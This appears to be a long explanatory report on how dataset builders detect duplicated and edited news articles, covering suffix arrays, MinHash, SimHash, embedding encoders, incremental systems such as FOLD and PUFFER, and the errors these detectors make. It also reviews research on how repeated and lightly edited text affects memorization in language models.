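Lee and colleagues illustrate suffix sorting with the word "banana". Its suffixes in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", which start at positions 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. Sorting places suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The neighbors "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" must occur twice in the word. For a dataset, the program goes through the sorted list once and records every pair of neighbors that share at least their first 50 tokens.

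Lee and colleagues chose a minimum match length of 50 tokens. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens were common in all their datasets because people often use the same phrases. When they inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand, they found no accidental ones, and they doubled that length to be safe. The 284 words that the third paper took from the agency are about seven times the minimum, so a suffix array would find them.

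The suffix array's weakness is that it needs an unbroken run of matching text. If an editor replaces one word in every 30, no 50-token passage is left intact, and the suffix array finds nothing. The Jaccard similarity between the two versions is still 0.72, which gives FineWeb's settings a 65% chance of a match. But in practice the two methods mostly agree. In C4, 77% of the documents that Lee and colleagues' near-duplicate method removed also contained at least one repeated 50-token passage.

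Suffix arrays also take a lot of space and time to build. The one for C4 took up 1.5 terabytes, more than four times the size of the text, and took almost 12 hours to build on a machine with 96 processor cores. Dataset builders therefore tend to run MinHash first. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues used it to shrink the dataset by nearly 40% before building the array. They expected the suffix array to catch pages whose shared passage was too small a part of the page for MinHash to detect, and pages that combined passages from many sources.

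After finding a repeated passage, the builders of a dataset have to decide which copies to delete. Lee and colleagues removed the passage from one of the two documents. Olmo 3's pipeline removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more but kept at least one occurrence of each, which deleted 14% of the remaining text. RefinedWeb's pipeline removed every occurrence. If the agency's story and the third paper's version both got past MinHash, RefinedWeb's rule would delete the 284 shared words from both pages, leaving the end of the agency's story on one and the local reporting on the other.

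### SimHash and embeddings

SimHash is an alternative to MinHash that compresses a page into a short fingerprint, often 64 bits long. The program hashes every shingle to 64 bits and keeps a total for each bit position. Each shingle adds one to the total if its bit in that position is 1 and subtracts one if it is 0. The fingerprint gets a 1 wherever the total is positive. Two pages that share most of their shingles get similar totals, so their fingerprints differ in few bits. SimHash was used to remove duplicates from ROOTS, a large multilingual training dataset.

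If each page's set of shingles is treated as a vector, the expected share of differing bits is the angle between the two vectors divided by 180 degrees. For the version with the new dateline, the angle is about 7 degrees, so two or three of the 64 bits should differ from the agency's fingerprint. For the third paper's version, the angle is about 44 degrees, so about 16 bits should differ, compared with 32 for unrelated pages. A program that accepts only a few differing bits would therefore find the version with the new dateline but miss the third paper's, much like FineWeb's MinHash.

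All these methods depend on runs of identical words or characters. Silcock and colleagues instead trained a neural network, called an encoder, to recognize copies. It turns each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. They trained it to place copies close together and other articles far apart, using about 36,000 pairs of articles copied from the same source and a similar number of pairs from different sources. About two thirds of the pairs from different sources were difficult cases rather than random pairs.

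To find duplicates, the program computes an embedding for every article, finds all pairs whose embeddings are closer than a set distance, and groups them into clusters. Silcock and colleagues also tried a clustering method that can split a group held together by only a few links, to limit the effect of false matches. They deduplicated 10 million articles on one graphics processor in 11 hours and 45 minutes, most of which was spent computing the embeddings. The encoder reads only about the first 512 tokens of an article, so differences after that point don't affect the result.

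Silcock and colleagues also added a second check, in which a slower network called a cross-encoder processed the two articles of each close pair together and classified whether they came from the same source. This was more accurate but would be far too slow for every pair in a large corpus. On the old newspaper articles they tested, both neural methods found copies more accurately than MinHash did.

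### Checking new articles against a growing corpus

The methods above need the whole dataset at the start, but news arrives every day. Rerunning them for each new batch would mean reprocessing years of old articles. Two systems published in 2026 instead keep a searchable index of accepted articles and check only the new ones against it.

Bore and colleagues built FOLD because ordinary banding slowed down badly as a collection grew. When a collection of news sentences grew to 30 million, IBM's banding program slowed from 7,823 documents a second to 139. FOLD arranges the accepted documents in a graph that links each one to as many as 128 similar documents. To check a new document, the program starts at one point in the graph and moves step by step to more similar neighbors. If any of the four closest documents it finds is at least 70% similar, the program discards the new document. Otherwise,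 it adds the document to the graph.

Ordinary MinHash signatures worked poorly for this search because most pairs of documents share almost none of their 112 numbers. Many neighbors therefore get the same low score, and the program has no basis for choosing between them. Counting the bits that differ between two signatures doesn't help, because unrelated numbers still have many bits in common by chance. Bore and colleagues instead used each of the 112 numbers to switch on one of 4,096 bits, and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the bits that were on. Different numbers occasionally switch on the same bit, which breaks the ties.

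At 30 million documents, FOLD still processed 220 to 551 documents a second, depending on the dataset, and found 94% to 97% of the duplicates that IBM's program found. CC-News grows by roughly 380,000 articles a day, so at those speeds FOLD could check a day's news in under half an hour. But Bore and colleagues tested it on at most 50 million documents, and all of CC-News is about 27 times larger. FOLD also has to keep its graph in memory.

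*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) avoids the memory problem by keeping the index on disk. It hashes each standard MinHash band to a 64-bit key and saves the keys from each new batch in sorted files. It then looks up each of a new article's keys in the older files and rejects the article if any key matches. With 16 bands, the index takes up 128 bytes per document, or about 174 gigabytes for all 1.36 billion articles in CC-News. An ordinary in-memory index needed about 6,500 bytes per document in the same tests. A graph set up to use as much memory as FOLD's exceeded the 900-gibibyte limit at 449 million documents.

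Each new batch adds files, which slows every later search, so PUFFER merges files of similar size from time to time. Merging 64 files into one made searches almost 18 times faster and didn't change which articles matched. PUFFER doesn't group pages into clusters, because common boilerplate would link huge numbers of pages and tracking those links would take too much memory.

Both systems keep whichever version arrived first, which is a problem when news stories are updated. Suppose the agency adds 40 words to the top of its story in the afternoon with the latest death toll. The new version has a similarity of 0.91 to the morning's, so either system would almost certainly reject it and keep the outdated figure. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled page in each cluster, which would usually favor the update.

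PUFFER also lets developers withdraw a whole dataset from the index, for example after a publisher demands its removal. In tests this took between 2 milliseconds and about six minutes, depending on how often the program had merged the files. Withdrawing a dataset stops its articles from blocking new ones, but doesn't bring back articles the program has already rejected because of them. If a developer withdraws a news agency's stories, the rejected copies from the agency's clients stay out of the corpus until the developer processes the later batches again.

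## Which news copies do detectors miss, and which pages do they wrongly merge?

Standard detectors find most lightly edited reprints of a news story, but they miss many copies that editors have cut heavily or mixed with local reporting. In tests from November 2026, one detector missed every article that a language model had reworded. Detectors also wrongly merge pages on different subjects, usually because the pages share boilerplate or come from the same template.

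Researchers measure these errors with recall, the share of true copies that a detector finds, and precision, the share of its matches that are true copies. Precision is fairly easy to estimate by reading a sample of the matches, but recall is harder because it depends on copies that no program has found.

### A collection with every copy labelled

Silcock and colleagues avoided this problem by using old newspapers. Newspapers usually printed a wire story within a day or so of one another, so people can find all its copies by reading the front pages from those days, however large the archive is. Their collection, NEWS-COPY, contains 122,876 pairs of copies among 27,210 articles that 973 American newspapers published between 1920 and 1977.

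Part of the collection is for training detectors. The rest covers two consecutive full days in 1930 and one full day each in 1955 and 1974. A program first grouped articles that shared at least 1% of their five-word sequences. Student assistants then separated false matches, merged groups that belonged together and checked every article still without a match. When two assistants labelled the same pairs, they agreed on 98.1%.

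The test used the days from 1930 and 1974, which have about 55,000 duplicate pairs among 101 million possible pairs. The score is the adjusted Rand index, which compares a program's clusters with those made by people. It is 100 if the clusters are identical and about 0 if the program groups articles at random.

| Detector | Both years | 1930 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
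| Comparison of all three-word shingles | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Encoder | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
| Encoder plus cross-encoder | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

Many true copies had little wording in common. Their average Jaccard similarity was only 23% with five-word shingles, and a pair at that level has about a one in 9,000 chance of matching at FineWeb's settings. In 19% of the pairs, the two articles shared no run of ten words.

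### Scanning errors and editors' cuts

These figures understate how well detectors would work on web pages, because the text came from scans, which introduce errors that web text doesn't have. In one AP story about inflation, the scanning software turned "goods" into "gaorls" and "items" into "ilems". One misread word can prevent up to ten shingles of ten words each from matching.

The 1974 scans were cleaner than the 1930 ones, so their scores are the better guide to web text. The gap between MinHash and the encoder was 10 points in 1974, compared with 28 in 1930. Across both years, correcting the spelling raised the full shingle comparison's score from 75.0 to 81.1, but raised MinHash's only to 75.9.

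Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023), in *RETSim*, raised MinHash's score on NEWS-COPY from 73.7 to 78.3 by tuning it more carefully. Their own small neural network scored 83.1 when it compared articles in pieces of 512 characters, but only 70.4 when it compared whole articles. This is probably because many of the true copies differ greatly in length, and a piece of a shortened article can still match a piece of the original.

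Editors' cuts, unlike scanning errors, are as common a problem online as in print. Silcock and colleagues examined 50 pairs of copies that their encoder had missed. Bad scanning explained 16 of them. In another 24, one article lacked its opening paragraphs, a large part of its middle or most of its text. Some of the openings may be missing because newspapers continue front-page stories on inside pages, but a web editor can make any of the other cuts.

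### Copies that MinHash missed in C4

Silcock and colleagues also ran the encoder, without retraining it, on two subsets of C4: about 13 million news articles and 90,671 patents. Nobody had labelled these pages, so the researchers checked samples of the clusters that only one of the two detectors had found.

| Subset | Detector | Pages in clusters | Errors among clusters only this detector found |
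|---|---|---|---|
| News | Encoder | 902,019 | 20% |
| News | MinHash | 81,994 | 44% |
| Patents | Encoder | 7,431 | 4% |
| Patents | MinHash | 733 | 16% |

The encoder found 11 times as many copied news articles as MinHash, but MinHash's settings put it at a disadvantage. It used ten-word shingles and a similarity threshold of 0.8, which would reject any version missing the last 30% of the story. The researchers chose these strict settings because NEWS-COPY's settings produced 40 times as many pairs as the encoder, many of them false. FineWeb's settings lie between the two, and the test doesn't show how well they would have worked.

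Loose settings also caused problems with newspapers. In a corpus of 10 million articles, MinHash's clusters averaged 11.6 copies, while reprinted articles in the labelled days averaged 6.3. MinHash also found only 486,460 separate stories, compared with 810,080 for the encoder. False matches had probably joined unrelated stories into large clusters.

Missed copies can also distort tests of language models. The encoder found copies in C4's news articles for 519 of the 7,132 passages in ReCoRD, a reading test made from news stories, while MinHash found copies for 2. GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained partly on Common Crawl, correctly answered 84% of 50 questions whose passages had copies and 70% of 50 whose passages did not. With so few questions, that difference could be due to chance.

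### Edited reprints on the web

Tests on CC-News avoid the scanning problem. Metales and colleagues made imitation client-paper versions of 200 articles, with the last 30% of each cut. Their MinHash detector matched 92% of these versions to the originals. The median similarity was 0.81, higher than one would expect after such a large cut.

The detector compares only the first 2,000 characters of each article, so it ignores much of what the editor removed. In the 404-word agency story from the previous section, the first 2,000 characters hold about 337 words. The newspaper that cut the last 120 words kept 284 of those, so its similarity to the original is 0.84 instead of 0.70. For the newspaper that made the same cut and added 100 words of local reporting, the similarity rises from 0.56 to 0.73. That copy's chance of a match at FineWeb's settings would rise from 13% to 67%.

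The method works badly if the local reporting comes first. If a paper prints 100 words of its own before the agency's full story, for example, the similarity is 0.80 for the whole texts but only 0.54 for the first 2,000 characters.

In practice, the choice matters less than these examples suggest. Of the CC-News articles that matched on their openings, 98% also matched on their full text. The 92% is probably too optimistic for news in general, because all 200 articles had the same kind of edit and none had local additions. Arakelyan and colleagues argue that the common threshold of 0.8 misses most news reprints, and they aimed for 0.72 in their Armenian dataset. But they used the same 14 bands of eight numbers as FineWeb, so their detector would miss the same copies.

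### Articles reworded by language models

Metales and colleagues also had three language models, phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reword the same 200 articles. The prompt asked the models to report each story as a different newspaper would, keeping every fact, name and number. The detector matched none of the 600 rewrites to their originals. Their median similarity was between 0.04 and 0.06, so no practical threshold would have helped.

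A rewrite usually keeps the names and figures, while a reporter who covers the event independently tends to find new ones. The researchers therefore tried an entity-novelty test. A program lists the people, places, organizations, dates, amounts and quotations in the first 2,500 characters of each article. If E(o) is the list for the earlier report and E(r) the list for the later one, the novelty of the later report is

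N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

Novelty is the share of the later report's items that don't appear in the earlier one. If the later report has 20 items and 16 of them are in the earlier one, its novelty is 4/20, or 0.2. The test treats any report with a novelty below 0.4 as a copy.

To check the test, two of the researchers labelled 250 pairs of articles that seemed to cover the same event, without seeing the scores. They agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports and that 63 came from the same source, such as one agency story or press release.

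| Later article | Median novelty | Identified as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 0.21 | 91% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 0.31 | 74% |
| Journalist's article from the same source | 0.57 | 17% |
| Independent report | 0.68 | 1% |

The test separates rewrites from independent reports very well, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 for the three models. This is the chance that a randomly chosen rewrite has lower novelty than a randomly chosen independent report. Two other methods did about as well. A standard measure of shared vocabulary that gives more weight to rare words reached 0.98, and comparing the named entities without the quotations reached 0.99.

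The test recognized only 17% of the journalists' articles because people who rework a wire story or press release usually add names and figures, which makes their articles look almost as new as independent reports. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 would catch 30% of the reworked articles but wrongly flag 5 of the 100 independent reports. Ordinary five-word shingles ranked these pairs better, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with about 0.6 for entities, because some of the articles kept long passages from the source. A search for shared passages might therefore find some articles that both MinHash and the entity test miss.

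Using the test to clean a training dataset would be harder than these results suggest. The researchers supplied the pairs to compare. A dataset builder would first have to find likely pairs among billions of pages, and MinHash can't find them. The test also doesn't compare what articles say about the people in them. If one report says a minister confirmed a plan and another says the minister denied it, both can mention the same entities, and deleting the second as a duplicate would remove the denial.

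### Updates and local inserts

Whether two articles count as copies sometimes depends on the purpose. In *Duplicate News Story Detection Revisited*, Alonso, Fetterly and Manasse (2013) studied news sites for a search engine, where the aim is to avoid showing readers the same story twice. Many of the stories were mostly syndicated text with a local headline, new captions and some local material. Editors had also moved paragraphs and changed the breaks between them. The researchers judged 52 pairs of articles to be duplicates, and in 10 of those pairs one article contained the other.

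Silcock and colleagues labelled a story and its later update as different articles, but their encoder often merged the two. Of 50 false matches in NEWS-COPY, 48 were separate reports on the same event. For example, AP sent out two reports on a 1974 vote in the House of Representatives to raise the minimum wage to $2 an hour, with much the same facts in slightly different words. In the C4 test, many of the errors involved updated stories.

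A detector that compares wording can't reliably distinguish an updated story from a copy with local material added. If a newspaper adds 100 words about a local resident to an agency's 404-word story, the new version's similarity to the original is 0.80. If the agency adds 100 words about new arrests, the similarity is also 0.80. Any threshold that removes the newspaper's version as a copy will also remove the agency's update, including the news of the arrests.

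### Pages that match because of boilerplate

Shared boilerplate caused all 27 false matches in the labelled CC-News sample. Such matches can easily happen when pages show little of their articles. If two pages each show 30 words of different stories followed by the same 200-word notice, their similarity is 0.77, and FineWeb's settings would match them 83% of the time.

Metales and colleagues deleted every line found in at least 20 articles, which raised precision in that sample from 0.82 to 0.97 but lost a few genuine matches. This rule can also delete news. If 20 outlets print an agency story with the same line breaks, the rule removes the whole story as boilerplate.

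Alonso and colleagues had found a similar problem in 5.5 million pages from news sites. They tested SpotSigs, an earlier method that compares only phrases near common words such as "the" and "said", which occur more often in articles than in menus. It still matched many pages that shared little except navigation text. Ignoring phrases that occurred on many pages raised the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.80 to 0.85. On a smaller collection with only 68 stories, SpotSigs did slightly better, probably because there was less repeated boilerplate.

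Another approach is to extract the article from each page before comparing pages. In *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection*, Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues tested four extraction programs on pairs of web pages with the same canonical link. They labelled 100 pairs per method and counted two pages as a match if their similarity was at least 0.9.

| Text compared | Precision | Recall |
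|---|---|---|
| Full page | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| jusText | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Jericho | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Trafilatura | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Boilerpipe | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The two programs that found more copies also made many more false matches. An extraction program can make different stories look identical by keeping the same notice from both pages and dropping the articles. It can also make two copies look unrelated by keeping the article from one page and something else from the other. With Trafilatura, which FineWeb's builders also used, 27% of the pairs shared no eight-word sequence after extraction, even though their canonical links indicated the same content.

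These errors affect exact matching too. Only 60% of the labelled pairs for which Boilerpipe extracted identical text were true duplicates, but a program that hashes extracted text would delete one page from every such pair. The samples were small and not specific to news, so the exact rates may not apply to a current pipeline.

### Two match reports from one template

Even when a detector correctly identifies templated pages, such as the earnings reports described earlier, as nearly identical in wording, removing one can delete a fact. Suppose a sports site generates 154-word reports that are identical except for their opening words, such as "Northfield beat Easton 3–1" and "Westbrook beat Harley 2–0". Only four of the 150 five-word shingles in each report differ, so the similarity is 0.95 and a match is almost certain. If the program keeps only the first report, the second result may disappear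 from the dataset.

Checking the edit distance doesn't help, since the reports differ in only three words. Replacing digits with zeros, as Arakelyan and colleagues did for their comparisons, makes the problem worse. If Northfield beats Easton 3–1 in August and 2–0 in March, the two reports become identical. Beam's developers accepted some false positives in exchange for speed and high recall. That tradeoff makes sense for most web pages but can cause problems for pages like these.

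Small changes to the template can have the opposite effect. If the text mentions a team in four more places, the similarity falls to 0.72 and the chance of a match at FineWeb's settings falls to 67%. With eight more mentions, the chance is about 10%, and the detector keeps most of the reports. Training on 10,000 of them would repeat the same sentence pattern 10,000 times, and only 30,000 of their 1.54 million words would give the teams and scores in the opening lines.

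In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found templated clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of pages that MinHash had left in their web data, including tax-rate pages for different places. They treated such pages as equivalent, although a reader would presumably want the tax-rate pages for the rates themselves. In RealNews, the encoder from NEWS-COPY found 27 clusters with more than 1,000 articles each, while strict MinHash found none. The 27 clusters were mostly templated text, such as obituaries from Hawaii and records of how many of a doctor's patients had filled antibiotic prescriptions.

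Embeddings can find these clusters but don't show which pages are safe to delete. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to check pairs with an embedding similarity of at least 0.99, it classified 37.5% of them as non-duplicates. Requiring several close matches before removing a page lowered the error rate to 28%. That rule suits huge templated clusters better than news, where most clusters are pairs.

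Some templates are safe to merge. The largest clusters in *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, mostly contained disclaimers and terms and conditions, and deleting extra copies of those loses little.

Dataset builders can also link similar pages instead of deleting them. In *Southern Newswires*, McRae (2025) used the NEWS-COPY method on newspapers from the American South and gave every version of a wire story a shared ID. This linked 9.6 million printed articles to 1.8 million original stories and kept all the local edits, so anyone who finds a wrong link can undo it. McRae compared only articles published around the same date. That would keep earnings reports from different quarters apart, but not reports on two games played the same Saturday. It also requires reliable publication dates, which most web datasets don't have.

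## Does repeated text get memorized more?

In controlled experiments, language models memorize a passage more strongly the more often it appears in their training data. Copies with small edits also increase memorization, often by more than half as much as exact copies. Memorization also depends on the size of the model and the dataset, since larger models memorize more and larger training datasets dilute the effect of each copy.

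### What memorization and extraction mean

A model has memorized a passage if its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, hold information about that particular text. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Researchers can't read a news story directly from the weights, so they usually infer memorization from extraction. They give the model the start of a training document and check whether its output matches the words that come next in the original.

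A correct continuation doesn't prove that the model memorized the document. A model can complete "earnings of 42 cents per" with "share" even if the earnings report wasn't in its training data. Some prompts also supply the answer. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted a model with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that weren't in it, and asked it to repeat them. It repeated both groups equally often. They also tested a method that searches for a short prompt to produce a chosen text. It worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a statement that a basketball player made long after the model was trained.

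To separate memorization from good guessing, Cooper and colleagues compared training passages with similar passages the model could not have seen. They used OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it. The model received the first 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the rest word for word.

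With endings of 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages but also about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been guessing. With endings of 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 new ones, and that one contained older text. Researchers usually require long matches because short ones are easier to guess.

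The new passages can also set the standard of proof. The researchers calculate the probability that the model produces a given ending, then count how many of the 5,000 new passages have endings at least as probable. If c of them do, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / 5,001

If four new passages score as high as the training passage, p is 5/5,001, or 0.1%. A passage the model had never seen would score that well about once in a thousand tries, provided the two groups are otherwise alike.

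A memorized passage may still be very hard to extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a similar comparison with a newer book by the same author. But only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the memorized text was far more probable than text from the newer book, though still too improbable to obtain by repeated prompting.

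Requiring exact matches can also hide memorization. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave an older Llama model the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 14%, but together with two close variants it had a probability of 36%. A test that checked only the model's most likely output for an exact match would have missed this memorization, because that output differed slightly from the book. This matters for news, where a model may have trained on several slightly different versions of a story.

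### Early findings

In 2021, Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicates, and one on C4 without repeated 50-token passages. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The researchers measured how much of the output was in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

After one pass over the data, the share of copied text was 1.926% for the original C4, 0.189% without near-duplicates and 0.138% without repeated passages. Removing duplicates cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14. After a second pass, the shares for the two deduplicated datasets rose to 0.264% and 0.168%, but the share for the original C4 fell to 1.571%.

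Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of training documents. When the document had duplicates, the model trained on the original C4 closely reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. It did so less often for unique documents, but that comparison is weaker evidence because many of the duplicates in C4 come from templates, and a model can often predict such text without memorizing any one page.

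A model trained on news also copied from its training data. Other researchers had trained GROVER on RealNews and published 25,000 articles it generated. Lee and colleagues found that 1.38% of the tokens in these articles belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in RealNews. They didn't report how often each passage occurred there.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues grouped training sequences by how often they occurred, from 2 to 900 times, and tested how many the model could complete. They reported that the share completed rose log-linearly with the number of copies, meaning each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 5 copies to 50 would add about as much as going from 50 to 500.

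Model size had a similar effect. A tenfold larger model memorized 19 percentage points more of the tested sequences, according to the survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023). In another comparison it describes, between two models of about 1.3 billion parameters, GPT-Neo completed 40% of the sequences from its training data, while GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed 6% of the same sequences. Most of GPT-Neo's success therefore came from its training rather than from how predictable the text was.

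When Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on models trained with other datasets, larger models again memorized more, but the relationship between memorization and the number of copies was less regular. They attributed this to peculiarities of the training sets. Researchers can't choose which texts occur 500 times in an ordinary dataset, and those texts may be unusual in other ways too.

### Hubble: repetition assigned at random

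Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by adding passages to the training data and choosing at random how often each one appeared. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained one model on the ordinary text and another on the same text with the passages added. Most passages appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, while smaller collections used only powers of 16.

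The added texts included passages from books, invented biographies, court cases, chats and test questions. The researchers used passages from Wikipedia entries about recent events as a stand-in for news articles. For headlines and other sentences, they also inserted one of two differently worded versions, then tested whether the model preferred the one it had seen.

The researchers first deleted 7,540 documents that already contained the chosen texts, so their counts of each text would be correct. They then placed each copy between two ordinary documents, with the usual markers at both ends. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and didn't reduce the models' general abilities.

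Random assignment matters because heavily repeated text usually differs from other text. On the web, a software license may appear a million times and a council report once. If a model completes the license more accurately, the cause could be the repetition or the license's predictable wording. Hubble randomly assigned passages to appear 0 or 64 times, so the wording in the two groups was about equally predictable on average. Any large difference in how well the model predicts them must come from the repetition.

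The next table shows how well a simple test could tell inserted texts from texts of the same kind with zero copies. The test uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. The score is again an AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All results are for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training | Passages from little-known books | Invented biographies | Test questions |
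|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | over 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The inserted texts were almost undetectable after a single copy but easy to recognize after 64. Recognizing such a text is much easier than extracting it. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss, but it took 16 copies before the model reproduced such passages word for word more often.

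Corpus size changed the results considerably. With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly every task. A passage with 64 copies appears about once every 1.6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 7.8 billion in the larger one. Wei and colleagues concluded that a text's frequency relative to the whole corpus matters more than the number of copies alone. They compared only two corpus sizes, so the exact relationship is still uncertain.

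The 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the smaller one at every level of repetition, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. A larger corpus had the opposite effect, so developers who increase both model and corpus size may see little overall change in memorization of a text with a fixed number of copies.

The timing of the copies also mattered. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with all the copies placed in one part of training. When the copies came only in the first quarter, the finished model had forgotten them. When they came only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they were spread throughout. Developers generally shuffle their data, which scatters the copies of a wire story even though newspapers published them on the same day. If a developer updates a model with each day's news, all the copies could arrive together near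 the end of training.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found a similar rise with repetition when they added test questions with their answers to 210 billion tokens of training data. Four copies raised the model's score on those questions by about 1 percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

### Why natural copies give a less clear answer

Counting the copies already in a dataset takes less compute than training new models, but without random assignment, frequently copied text may differ from other text in ways that also affect memorization. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up how often 747 sentences from six novels occurred in the training data of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The same sentence could be common in one dataset and rare in the other. If copies matter, the model trained on more copies of a sentence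 should predict it better.

Repeated text was memorized only slightly more. The rank correlation was about −0.08 for models with around 7 billion parameters, where −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. For models with about 13 billion parameters, the correlation was even weaker and could have been due to chance.

Nik Khah also ran a simpler test on one OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, checking whether the model's loss was lower for sentences in its training data than for sentences with no exact match there. Most of the unmatched sentences differed from a real sentence by one word. The AUC was 0.60 for ordinary sentences from the novels and 0.83 for 12 famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. But famous lines are common in both datasets, and people also discuss and imitate them, so the higher score could come from the exact copies or from this other text.

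Hubble found far stronger effects with only 64 copies, probably partly because Nik Khah used sentences of 10 to 16 words, which give much less evidence than whole passages. Some sentences counted as absent may also have been in the data with different punctuation.

### Copies with small changes

The copies counted so far were all exact, but editors often change wire stories. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measures how much an altered copy, which it calls a fuzzy duplicate, adds to the memorization of the original.

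In one experiment, researchers had a language model write passages of exactly 100 tokens, so that the passages would not already exist on the web. For each passage, they flipped a coin to decide whether to add it and several altered copies to the training data or leave out the whole set. They then continued training four existing models, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and tested how well each model's predictions separated the passages that were included from those that were left out.

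The researchers repeated the experiment with different numbers of exact copies and compared the results. If ten altered copies have the same effect as 6.5 exact ones, each altered copy counts as 0.65 of an exact copy. They call this number the exact duplicate equivalent.

An earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), gave a score of 0.59 for one copy of a passage and 0.90 for ten exact copies, on the same scale as the Hubble table. Replacing four of the roughly 100 tokens in each of nine of the ten copies lowered the score only to 0.87, while replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68.

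In the 2026 experiments, a copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, the figure was 0.13 to 0.19. Inserting tokens had a smaller effect. One random token after every 20 lowered the figure to 0.83, and ten in each gap lowered it to 0.70. Reversing the relative order of only 10% of token pairs had a larger effect, lowering the figure to about 0.53.

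Memorization depended more on shared wording than on shared meaning. When language models paraphrased the passages, each paraphrase counted for 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy. The highest figure came from GPT-4o, whose paraphrases also kept the most four-token sequences from the original. A copy with 15 tokens replaced by random ones, which often ruins the meaning, counted for 0.43 of an exact copy.

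Paraphrases can still teach a model the facts in a text. Wei and colleagues trained Hubble models on biographies that another language model had reworded in several ways. When the biographies were repeated many times, the larger of these models recalled personal details from a name alone better than the model trained on exact copies. A chatbot's rewrite of a news story may therefore help a model memorize the story's facts a good deal, but its wording only a little.

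### A wire story in 40 versions

Suppose 40 newspapers each print a slightly different edit of a news agency's story, and one passage is 100 tokens long, or about 75 words. The following calculation multiplies the figures from Shilov and colleagues by 40. It is only an illustration, because it assumes that every version contains the passage and that the effects of altered copies can be added together.

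| How each version differs from the agency's passage | Value of each copy | 40 versions count as |
|---|---|---|
| One extra token after every 20 | 0.83 | 33 exact copies |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 | 24–26 exact copies |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 | 5–8 exact copies |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 | 5–14 exact copies |

With light edits, the passage would count as about 25 exact copies, even though no two newspapers printed the same text. That is between the 16 copies that left a clear trace in Hubble's larger corpus and the 64 that made texts easy to recognize.

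The same story would matter much less in a corpus the size of FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as Hubble's larger corpus. If only relative frequency mattered, even 40 exact copies in FineWeb would have about the same effect as one or two copies in Hubble, where a single copy was barely detectable. But many current models are far larger than Hubble's, and developers may train them on news articles more than once. No one has tested whether the dilution effect holds at that scale.

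### What else affects memorization

Two passages with the same number of copies can be memorized to very different degrees. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied about 10,000 sequences from the training data of the Pythia models and divided them by whether the model could reproduce at least half of the continuation. Among the memorized sequences, the average memorization score rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as repetitions increased from 0 to 60. Among the others, the score didn't rise steadily with repetition.

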